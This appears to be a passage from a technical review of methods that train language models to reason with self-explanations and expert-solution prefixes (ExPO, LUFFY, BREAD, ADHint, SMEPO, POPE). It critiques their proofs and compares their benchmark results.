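The lemma is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. The derivative is negative when π_s is below one half, so the inner product rises as the trace becomes less likely. It does not have to approach zero either, because as π_s shrinks, the inner product approaches C times the sum of the other squared probabilities minus π_t, which can be large. Holding the other probabilities fixed is also a problem, since all the probabilities have to add up to one.

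Suppose, for example, there are only three traces: the correct one used for training, a second correct one with probability 1%, and a wrong one with the remaining probability.

| Probability of the training trace | T₁ | T₂ | T₁ + T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00198C | 0.00967C | 0.01165C |
| 10% | 0.16022C | 0.00692C | 0.16714C |

For the improbable trace, T₂ is about five times T₁. The step mostly lowers the score of the dominant wrong trace, which benefits the second correct trace too. Training on the probable trace still improves the success rate about 14 times as much as training on the improbable one, so the example agrees with ExPO's advice even though T₁ does not dominate. T₂ does vanish if the training trace is the only correct one, because every other reward is then zero, regardless of the inner products.

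The argument is harder to sustain for real traces because T₁ depends on the probability of the whole sequence, which is negligible for both an ordinary long trace and a terse expert solution. If T₁ were decisive, it would favor the terse solution. Any visible improvement must therefore come from T₂, as training on one trace makes many related correct traces more probable.

The assumption of perpendicular gradients also fails for related traces. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that the inner product between the gradients of two responses to the same prompt grows as the responses share more tokens. In an experiment with GPT-2 small, the gradients for some shared tokens pointed in almost the same direction. This suggests a different reason to prefer in-distribution traces. A solution in the model's own style shares more steps and phrases with the other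 correct solutions the model might write, so training on it may raise the probability of more of them. ExPO's experiments are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

### What knowing the answer guarantees

The proof for the second property is sounder. Let X be p(y | x, r), the chance that reasoning r leads to the correct answer, with r drawn from the unaided model. The average of X is the model's success rate, E[X]. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each piece of reasoning by X/E[X], so the average of X after conditioning is E[X²]/E[X]. The variance of X is E[X²] − E[X]², which cannot be negative, and therefore

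E[X²] / E[X] ≥ E[X]

ExPO proves in Lemma 2 that, on average, reasoning drawn with knowledge of the answer is at least as likely to lead to it as reasoning drawn without. Lin and colleagues show that the average gain is Var(X)/E[X], where X is the probability that an attempt drawn without the answer leads to it. If all the model's attempts are equally likely to reach the answer, conditioning on it changes nothing. The gain is large when a few attempts are much more likely to reach the answer than the rest.

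Suppose that a model has only two ways of approaching a problem.

| Reasoning | Probability without the answer | Chance of reaching the answer | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Conditioning raises the success rate from 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) to 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), but half of the conditioned explanations are still weak. ExPO's formula attaches the correct answer to whatever explanation the model writes, so the weak ones become positive examples too. The developer could remove most of them by having the model write an answer from each explanation without seeing the correct one, then keeping only the explanations that led to the correct answer. Of those left, 90% would be sound.

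The lemma guarantees only a better chance of reaching the answer, and showing that the reasoning is better in any other sense requires an extra assumption. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves a more general version, in which conditioning does not lower the average of any other quality score that is not negatively correlated with X. Soundness usually meets this condition, but not always. If a weak model often makes mistakes in long derivations and often guesses the right round number, its careful attempts reach the answer less often than its guesses, so conditioning on the answer makes careful attempts rarer.

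Lemma 2, like the result by Lin and colleagues, applies to the exact posterior, so experiments are needed to test whether a model writes better explanations when the answer is in its prompt.

### Self-explanations and expert solutions

Zhou and colleagues give an example from MATH. A box contains three cards that are black on both sides, one that is black on one side and red on the other, and two that are red on both sides. Someone picks a card at random and sees a red side. What is the chance that the other side is red too? Five sides are red and four of them are on the all-red cards, so the answer is 4/5.

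Without the answer in its prompt, the model counted five red sides but placed all five on the all-red cards, so it answered 1. When given the answer, it wrote that four of the five red sides belong to those cards and reached 4/5. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the answer helping the model find the pivotal step. But the full explanation also contains two errors. It counts six sides in the box, although the six cards have 12, and so gives the chance of seeing red as 5/6. It later refers to four cards with two red sides each, although there are only two. Training on this explanation makes the model more likely to produce the errors as well as the pivotal step.

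Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare self-explanations with unaided attempts by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the test problems of MATH and GSM8K. GPT-4o consistently preferred the self-explanations. It judged them by the number of correct steps, a criterion that favors more detailed text and may not penalize errors.

Lin and colleagues describe a case that is harder to judge. They asked Qwen3-1.7B which of ten renewable energy sources has the highest *capacity factor*, the ratio of a plant's actual output to its maximum. The model chose hydroelectric power, whose capacity factor it had overestimated. When it was given the correct answer, geothermal energy, it considered how droughts and seasons affect hydroelectric plants, and its estimates for both sources became more accurate. GPT-5 found no sign in the text that the model had been given the answer. The text would look much the same whether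 the answer prompted the model to recall facts it had neglected or the model adjusted its estimates until they gave the required result.

Zhou and colleagues report that self-explanations have a significantly lower negative log-likelihood than expert solutions under Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The caption to this comparison does not mention dividing by length, which matters because the responses can differ greatly in length. For the problem 9!/8!, the expert solution writes out the factorials and cancels terms in a single line. The self-explanation is several times longer because it defines a factorial and observes that 9! = 9 × 8! before dividing. An average per token would favor the self-explanation if its wording is more predictable, but a total would favor it only if the expert's tokens were several times as surprising. A lower average would support the ordinary idea of fit but not ExPO's first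 property, which refers to the probability of the whole response.

The comparison also covers all the test problems, including many that the model can solve unaided. On those, the model can write much the same thing whether or not it is given the answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that the two distributions are close in general because their prompts differ by only a few tokens. That is weak evidence, since a few tokens can change a model's output completely, and on an unsolved problem the answer has to change the output for the method to work.

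### ExP-DPO

The version of ExPO for DPO uses a self-explanation as the preferred response and an unaided attempt as the rejected one. Let Δ₊ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response since the start, and Δ₋ the same for the rejected response. DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. In the *offline* variant, the initial model writes all the explanations and attempts before training. In the *online* variant, the current model writes new ones after each large batch of updates.

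Zhou and colleagues found that when they used expert solutions as the preferred responses in DPO, the loss quickly became very low but the model did not get much better at mathematics. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert solution starts with a log-probability of −400 and the model's own wrong attempt with −100. If training raises the expert solution to −380 and leaves the wrong attempt unchanged, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the expert solution is still 280 nats less probable than the wrong attempt.

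The preferred response can even become less probable, because the loss depends only on the difference. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* shows that, to first order, a DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to ‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩, where g₊ and g₋ are the gradients for the preferred and the rejected response. The change is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and g₋ is larger. In DPO training of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summarization, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall.

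This result is awkward for ExPO, because similar responses have similar gradients. In the experiment with GPT-2 small, the model learned to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred response became more probable only when the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative". When both continued with the same phrase, the preferred response became less probable, and its probability fell more steeply when the phrase was longer. Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage that a self-explanation differs only slightly from the model's failed attempt, since the contrast shows where the reasoning should change. The gradient analysis suggests that DPO is also most likely to lower the probabilities of both responses on such pairs.

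In the experiments, self-explanations nevertheless usually gave better results than expert solutions. The table shows pass@4 in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Offline, self-explanations | Offline, expert solutions | Online, self-explanations | Online, expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
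| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations outperformed expert solutions by 7.0 to 11.1 points in seven of the eight comparisons. Expert solutions did better by 3.4 points on MATH with the online Llama model, although Zhou and colleagues write that self-explanations were consistently better.

Online training added an average of 9.5 points with expert solutions and 6.6 with self-explanations. Zhou and colleagues attribute its benefit to fresh explanations, which stay in-distribution as the model changes. But an expert's solution is the same in every round, so the gain with expert solutions presumably came from fresh *rejected* responses. The gain with self-explanations may also have come mainly from these. An experiment that renewed only the explanations or only the rejected responses could settle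 this.

### ExP-GRPO

For GRPO, Zhou and colleagues add one term to the objective:

GRPO objective + β × log π(r̃, y | x)

Here r̃ is a self-explanation, y is the correct answer, and β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, is 0.04 in all the main experiments. The new term is ordinary SFT on the self-explanation. It applies even when every rollout for a problem fails, so that problem still contributes to training. Once the model starts to solve the problem, GRPO has both successes and failures to compare and can continue training the model on its own.

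The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, whose problems are rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. One comparison model was trained with the same extra term, but using expert solutions instead of self-explanations.

| Difficulty | ExP-GRPO, pass@4 | GRPO with SFT on expert solutions, pass@4 | GRPO, pass@4 | Untrained model, pass@64 | Untrained model, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 96% | 95% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
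| Level 2 | 91% | 89% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 86% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Level 4 | 76% | 65% | 39% | 32% | 42% |
| Level 5 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

Of the roughly 900 additional test problems that ExP-GRPO solved compared with GRPO, about half were at level 4 and 30% at level 5.

The level 5 results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve with enough attempts. The untrained model solved 9% of these problems in 128 attempts, while ExP-GRPO solved 23% in four. At least 14% of the problems, or around 185, were therefore solved by ExP-GRPO but not by the untrained model. These are test problems, so the model could not have memorized their explanations in training.

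The baselines look suspiciously low, however. Averaged over all five levels, the untrained model solved about 50% of the problems in 64 attempts. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a MATH score of 42.6% for the 3B model before instruction tuning, and if that is for single attempts, 64 attempts should bring the score far above 50%. Zhou and colleagues used a very simple prompt and a program that compares final answers, so some correct solutions may have failed because of their format. SFT on complete solutions teaches the expected format directly, whereas GRPO can reinforce it only when some rollouts already use it. This could explain part of the gap between 23% and 2%. The gap between 23% and 12% is better evidence, since both models had complete solutions to learn from.

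A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) supports the idea that a few positive examples can restart stalled training. Its artificial problems require a series of decisions, and the hard ones include four difficult decisions that also occur in other problems. After three passes through the data, GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy test problems and none of the hard ones. A model that gets each difficult decision right 5% of the time gets all four right about six times in a million, so GRPO has almost no successes to reinforce. A method that gave the model parts of a reference solution solved 99.5% of the hard problems, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. These were enough because the same decisions recurred across problems. Unlike ExPO, this method trains only on guided responses that have passed a check. In a related result, Lin and colleagues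 found that RAVR matched or exceeded GRPO on two general benchmarks with 8 rollouts per question, compared with GRPO's 24.

ExP-GRPO also did better than its competitors with models of other sizes. These are again the results of four attempts per problem on MATH.

| Model | ExP-GRPO | GRPO with SFT on expert solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 40.5% | 35.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.2% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
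| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 58.9% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7% | 61.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.2% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.9% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

ExPO's gain over GRPO was 12 to 18 points for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and 5 and 7 points for the two larger ones. Larger models solve more of MATH unaided, which leaves fewer problems on which GRPO stalls. But Zhou and colleagues also trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so size may not be the only cause of the smaller gain. Most of their evidence comes from models with about 3 billion parameters and from two mathematics benchmarks that are easy for the leading models of 2026. They expect ExPO to work for programming and science too, but did not test it on either.

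### Flawed explanations as anchors

One objection to ExPO is that it trains models on explanations with mistakes in them. Zhou and colleagues reply that the model does not simply memorize the explanations. They say an explanation moves the model towards a promising region, where GRPO refines the reasoning by trial and error. They also suggest lowering β during training to gradually reduce the influence of the explanations, but they tested only fixed values. The largest, 0.5, gave worse results, which they attribute to too much reliance on imperfect explanations, and 0.01 led to slower learning.

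The reply works only for mistakes that lead to wrong answers, because GRPO makes such rollouts less probable once others succeed. GRPO's reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that repeats the false count of the sides in the card problem and still arrives at 4/5 receives full reward. GRPO also provides no refinement on problems that the model continues to fail, where the self-explanation remains the only source of improvement.

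The weight of the SFT term also affects how far the explanations act as mere anchors. In the published formula, GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, while the SFT term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the explanation. With eight rollouts of 300 tokens and an advantage of 1, each rollout token has a weight of about 0.0004, compared with 0.04 for each explanation token. Training software usually averages SFT losses over tokens, which would reduce the weight of each token in a 300-token explanation to about 0.0001. The model mostly imitates its explanations when the SFT term is summed, but mostly explores when it is averaged.

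Zhou and colleagues describe the explanations in ExP-GRPO as initially generated, so they also become less in-distribution as the policy changes. ExP-DPO's online variant is meant to prevent this drift. GRPO still generates new rollouts throughout training, which may limit the harm.

Zhou and colleagues accept that the method has a limit. If a model cannot produce better reasoning even when given the answer, they consider the problem too hard for reinforcement learning to help much. Mendes and colleagues appear to have reached that limit with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got worse at competition mathematics after training on its own explanations of problems it could not solve. For such problems, the model probably needs to see part of a solution as well as the answer.

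## BREAD and later work: how much of an expert's solution to show

Expert solutions can help where the answer alone does not, but they bring back the problem that the text may be out of distribution for the model. Methods differ in how much of the solution they use, whether they put it in the prompt or the training targets, and how strongly they train the model to reproduce it.

### LUFFY: the whole trace as one more rollout

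The simplest way to bring an expert into GRPO is to count the expert's trace as a rollout. Yan, Li and colleagues do this with LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025). Each group contains seven of the model's own rollouts and one trace by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without the usual division by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's rollouts fail, the mean is 1/8, so the expert trace has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed rollout has −0.125. The expert's advantage shrinks as more of the model's rollouts succeed and reaches zero when all seven do, so the model imitates the expert less as it improves.

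When training text comes from another writer, developers usually weight each token by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the writer. LUFFY sets the writer's probability to 1, which leaves only the model's probability, π. Since the gradient of π is π × ∇ log π, an expert token with 1% probability under the model gets a hundredth of the weight it would have in SFT. Yan and colleagues found that the model then reinforced the expert tokens that were already likely, neglected the others and soon stopped exploring. They replaced π with π/(π + 0.1), which changes the weight on ∇ log π to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)².

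| Probability of the expert's token | Weight with π | Weight with π/(π + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.090 |

The change multiplies the weight of very rare tokens by at most about ten. A token at 15 nats of surprisal still has a weight of about three in a million, so the steps least likely under the model have almost no effect on training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from off-policy prefixes, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for the constant in its own LUFFY runs and also chose 0.1.

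LUFFY with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks. Yan and colleagues also report that LUFFY could train Llama-3.1-8B on problems of varying difficulty, while ordinary reinforcement learning worked only on a simplified set.

Later results are less favorable. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 15,000 mathematics problems with LUFFY and with GRPO. Xia and colleagues reuse those results for two of the models, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

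| Model | Untrained | GRPO | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's traces differ so much from the smaller model's own writing that the harm outweighs the benefit of having more correct examples. LUFFY's design would make this problem worse for a weak model. On a problem with a success rate of 5%, all seven rollouts fail 70% of the time, which leaves the expert trace as the only positive example. At a success rate of 40%, this happens 3% of the time. The weaker model therefore imitates the expert more often, although it is probably less able to follow the expert's reasoning. But the two models also differ in family and in how much mathematics their earlier training included, so the comparison does not show that size is the cause.

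*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the model's weakness is the whole explanation. When LUFFY was reimplemented for models that answer questions about images, training collapsed after about 40 steps as the responses grew longer and more random. The expert traces averaged 3,100 tokens, about seven times the 400 to 500 that the Qwen2.5-VL models normally wrote. However, the worst result came from a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 27.5% with LUFFY and 61.3% with GRPO. On text-only mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY scored 52.5%, above GRPO's 50.0%. Whole traces can therefore work, but the outcome is hard to predict from the model's ability alone.

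### BREAD: a prefix only when the model fails

In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from a similar failure in SFT. They fine-tuned two models from one family on the same 1,000 difficult problems, using traces from either Gemini or DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 49.4% to 42.6% with Gemini's traces and 40.8% with DeepSeek-R1's, while the 3B model changed by less than one point. On GPQA, the smaller model fell from 25.8% to 17.7% with Gemini's traces and 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1's. Random guessing would give 25% on these four-choice questions, so some of the loss probably comes from answers that were unfinished or in the wrong format.

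BREAD (Branched Rollouts from Expert Anchors) uses the expert's text as a starting point. It handles each training problem as follows.

1. The model writes eight rollouts from the problem alone. If at least one is correct, BREAD uses this group for an ordinary GRPO update.
2. If all eight fail, BREAD divides the expert trace into ten parts of roughly equal length, called *episodes*, cutting only between sentences or paragraphs.
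3. BREAD adds the first five episodes to the prompt, and the model writes eight new rollouts.
4. If all of these fail, BREAD tries a longer prefix. If all succeed, it tries a shorter one. Each time it halves the range of remaining lengths, a procedure known as *binary search*.
5. When a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, BREAD uses it for the GRPO update and keeps the prefix in the training prompt.

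Suppose the model fails without help and always succeeds when shown five episodes of the expert's solution. BREAD next tries two, and all eight rollouts fail. It then tries three, and four rollouts succeed, so the model trains on that group. The search requires at most about four extra groups per problem.

The expert's prefix is in the user's message, after the question, and the model begins its own answer from there. The loss covers only what the model writes, so the expert's tokens receive no gradient. The benefit of training with the prefix therefore has to carry over to prompts that contain only the problem.

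Training with part of an expert's solution may carry over to solving problems without it, because BREAD teaches the end of a solution first. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. Given the first seven steps, it succeeds once in eight. As it gets better at the last steps, it needs less of the expert's solution, until it needs none.

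Zhang, Huang and colleagues analyze this with a random walk, in which the student moves one place left or right at random and receives a reward only for reaching place K. The expert gets there in T jumps that are too long for the student to copy, so SFT teaches the student nothing. A random walk needs about d² steps to cover a distance d, so the whole route takes about K² steps. If the student starts from the expert's last stop, then the one before it, and so on, it covers T stretches of length K/T, which takes about T × (K/T)² = K²/T steps. With K = 100 and T = 10, the total falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants. The proof is for a simplified algorithm that memorizes successful endings and joins them together. It shows how branching can help, but does not establish that a language model will learn to write the prefix itself.

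There is some experimental evidence that it does. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the first 40% of the expert trace in the prompt, and its accuracy also rose on questions without any prefix. During BREAD training, the share of problems with no successful unaided rollout fell steadily.

The main experiments used two models and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder NuminaMath-CoT. In one comparison, the model first went through SFT on the same expert traces that BREAD had needed.

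| Model and problems | GRPO | SFT on all expert traces, then GRPO | SFT on the traces BREAD needed, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% | 53.7% | 50.2% | 64.7% |

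On MATH, BREAD did about as well as SFT on every trace followed by GRPO, but needed an expert for only 19% of the problems. On NuminaMath-CoT, it needed one for 37%, and the 3B model gained 17 points over GRPO while the 1.5B model gained only 1.4. The smaller model may often have been unable to use the prefix. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a student that cannot follow the argument may fail even when shown the full solution.

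The BREAD paper also collected 500 NuminaMath-CoT problems that the 3B model still failed to solve in three attempts after SFT, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. BREAD clearly improved the model's performance on the test problems, while GRPO, SFT and their combination improved it little or not at all. On the full dataset, BREAD reached the best competitor's final accuracy in a quarter of the training steps and used an estimated 75% less computation, even counting the extra rollouts.

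One competitor, which closely resembles LUFFY, replaces one of GRPO's eight rollouts with the complete expert trace on every problem. On NuminaMath-CoT with the 3B model, it did noticeably better than plain GRPO but worse than BREAD. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute BREAD's advantage to having the student write more of the solution, which narrows the gap between the expert's style of reasoning and the student's. But BREAD shows less of the trace, uses it only on failed problems and gives its tokens no gradient, and any of these three differences could explain the result.

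### How long the prefix should be

ADHint varies the amount of help more directly. For each problem, the model first writes eight unaided rollouts. ADHint then sets the length of the prefix, as a share of the expert trace, to roughly

w = w_max × (1 − success rate)

and the model writes eight more rollouts that continue from it. If w_max is 20%, a problem that the model never solves gets the first 20% of the trace, and one that it solves half the time gets 10%. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 17,000 image problems with four values of w_max and tested it, without prefixes, on six benchmarks.

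| Maximum prefix | Accuracy with the most probable tokens | Average accuracy of eight sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 56.5% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| 40% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

When prefixes were limited to 20% of the expert's solution, between 50% and 70% of the rollouts with prefixes succeeded, which is close to ideal for GRPO. Longer prefixes made success too easy. But 20% is not a general rule. A fifth of a 3,100-token trace is 620 tokens, which is longer than this model's usual complete answer. For text-only mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zhang, Tan and colleagues used a maximum of 40%, and ADHint reached 55.9%, compared with 50.0% for GRPO.

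A percentage also doesn't show what the prefix contains. *Hint Tuning*, whose main aim is to shorten reasoning, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct gradually longer prefixes of traces by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family. It used 30 problems from each of three recent mathematics competitions. The Instruct model needed no prefix on 36–50% of the problems, depending on the competition. When it succeeded with a partial prefix, the shortest sufficient one contained on average 27.5% of the trace's episodes but only 11.9% of its tokens. An episode ends where the reasoning model starts to check or reconsider its work, with a phrase such as "let me verify".

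Longer prefixes did not consistently help. On 68–75% of the problems, the model succeeded with some prefix and then failed with a longer one. *Hint Tuning* attributes this to a few pivotal episodes, with others acting as distractions. A reasoning trace includes false starts, and a prefix that stops in the middle of one could mislead the model. Some of the fluctuation may also be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of success at every prefix length and makes one attempt at each, it has only an 11% chance of succeeding at ten lengths in a row.

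This result matters for BREAD because its binary search assumes that longer prefixes make success more likely. If the model fails with five episodes, BREAD never tries one to four, even if two would have been enough. It may therefore show more of the solution than necessary, or miss a useful prefix. BREAD's traces mostly have fewer than 20 steps, which may make it rarer for a longer prefix to do worse than a shorter one.

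### Training on the expert's tokens

ADHint falls between BREAD, which computes no gradient on the expert's tokens, and LUFFY, which computes one on all of them. It treats the expert's prefix as the start of the model's own response, so its tokens can contribute to the update, but it limits their contribution in two ways.

The first limit depends on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. ADHint compares the entropy at each position in the prefix with the average over the part the model wrote. A position gets full weight when the two are equal, less as they diverge, and none when its entropy is less than half or more than twice the average. The second limit removes the gradient from the whole prefix when the rollout has a negative advantage, so that a mistake in the model's continuation does not make the expert's correct opening less likely.

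Removing the first limit lowered the average accuracy of eight sampled attempts from 59.2% to 55.9%, and removing the second lowered it to 57.6%. Without the first, the model's unaided responses quickly became as long as those with prefixes, and much less varied. Narrowing the permitted range of entropies also lowered accuracy, to 58.6%, which weakly suggests that some training on the expert's tokens helps. Zhang, Tan and colleagues do not report a run in which those tokens received no gradient.

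Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how well an expert's token fits the model's distribution, since it does not depend on which token the expert wrote. Where the model is moderately uncertain, an expert token to which it assigns almost no probability can pass the test. As in LUFFY, that low probability then limits the token's weight.

Two other methods in the ADHint experiments differ on the same choice. Both give a prefix only on problems that the model fails, and lengthen it until a rollout succeeds. GHPO puts the prefix in the prompt and does not train on it, while HintGRPO puts it in the response and does. GHPO scored higher with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (51.8% to 43.7%), but HintGRPO scored higher with Qwen3-VL-8B (54.4% to 46.5%). On text-only mathematics they were within 0.1 points. Neither choice is clearly better, and the methods also use different prefix lengths. Plain GRPO outperformed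 both methods with both vision-language models.

ADHint also changes how it calculates advantages. If rollouts with and without prefixes form a single group, those with prefixes supply most of the successes and dominate the update. In training, the rewards of rollouts with prefixes kept rising while the rewards of unaided rollouts collapsed. ADHint therefore multiplies the advantage of each success by the success rate of the whole group divided by the success rate of rollouts of the same kind (with or without a prefix). If two of eight unaided rollouts and six of eight with prefixes succeed, an unaided success counts double and a success with a prefix counts two thirds. Without this correction, the final scores fell by only 0.9 and 1.5 points, which is surprisingly little given that the model was losing the ability to solve problems unaided.

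### Complete traces with the answer hidden

In *Hide to Guide*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the model read the expert's complete trace during GRPO without training on it. They used 1,000 problems in each of three areas and tested the models without traces. The masked version, called SMEPO, blanks out some of the trace's content.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with complete traces in the prompt | GRPO with masked traces in the prompt |
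|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 47.6% | 41.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, programming | 56.5% | 55.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, searching for answers | 45.6% | 23.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.4% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.6% |

Complete traces did worse than no traces in every row. Liu and colleagues argue that the model earns its reward by copying. A rollout that copies the answer from the prompt scores as well as one that works it out, so GRPO reinforces copying, which is useless once the trace is removed. In programming, the model's code did become much more similar to the expert's program. In the search task, the model seems to have relied on the trace and stopped making proper searches. It scored 23.2%, barely above its 20.8% before training.

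LUFFY has a different problem. The model never sees the expert's trace when it writes, so it cannot copy it, but it trains on text that may differ greatly from what it would write itself. On the same mathematics problems with the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, LUFFY scored 46.9%, well above the 41.0% for complete traces in the prompt and just below GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the small loss for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to its stronger reasoning, but its developers had already trained it on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so its training had covered the expert's way of reasoning.

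SMEPO hides the parts of the expert's trace that the reward depends on and leaves the plan visible. It masks every number in mathematics, the expert's code in programming, and, in search tasks, the names of people, places and other things that could reveal the answer. Liu and colleagues compared this with other ways of withholding part of the trace on mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Expert text in the prompt | Average accuracy |
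|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 47.6% |
| First 25% | 47.1% |
| First 50% | 44.7% |
| First 75% | 46.1% |
| Complete trace | 41.0% |
| Complete, with random words masked | 39.1% |
| Complete, with the final answer masked | 43.2% |
| Complete, with the answer masked wherever it occurs | 48.0% |
| Complete, with all numbers masked | 50.3% |

The shortest prefix did best in this table, as it did in ADHint. BREAD's comparison is consistent with this, since part of a trace worked better than all of it. The results conflict on whether a prefix is better than none. The 25% prefix scored half a point below GRPO, and the whole deficit came from GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues gave every problem the same share of the trace, whereas BREAD and ADHint give more help on harder problems. This cannot be the full explanation, because GHPO, which helps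 only with failed problems, scored 44.3% on the same data.

The masking results suggest that the content of the help matters more than its length. Hiding the answer wherever it occurs removes very little text, but it raised accuracy by 7 points over the complete trace. Random masking removed as much text as SMEPO and made results worse. When Liu and colleagues combined SMEPO's masking with GHPO's prefixes, using GHPO's original training data, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.6%. A prefix can reveal intermediate results even if it stops well before the end, and a model that uses them to reach the answer does not learn to derive them.

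## POPE: continuing from the opening of a human solution

Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) uses the opening of an expert's solution much as BREAD does, but on problems that a capable reasoning model almost never solves. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. With a shorter limit, a problem can look hard only because the model runs out of tokens, and models learn such problems fairly easily by shortening their reasoning.

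The untrained model still occasionally solves problems that pass this strict filter. Qu and colleagues measured its success rate on the hard set at 0.57%. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, about one GRPO group in 22 would contain a success, so the model would still have a little to learn from.

### Choosing and using the prefix

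POPE prepares its data once, before training.

1. The developer collects a solution to each hard problem.
2. The model attempts the problem with openings of several evenly spaced lengths in its prompt. The developer keeps the shortest opening that leads to at least one correct rollout.
3. If no opening works, the developer picks one at random that is shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Each problem enters the training set twice, once alone and once with its prefix. The guided version includes an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already contains and continue from where it stops.
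5. GRPO trains the model on the two versions in equal numbers.

Like BREAD, POPE uses the human text only as context, so GRPO never directly raises the probability of the human's words. Unlike BREAD, POPE keeps the same prefix for each problem throughout training and always trains on the problem without the prefix too.

The solutions vary in quality, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of them. One solution labeled "human" concerns the smallest set of distinct real numbers in which every number is the sum of k others. It contains no real proof, and its second step begins by stating the answer, that k + 4 numbers are enough. A prefix that included this sentence would let the model copy the answer, a weakness Liu and colleagues also found in other prefixes.

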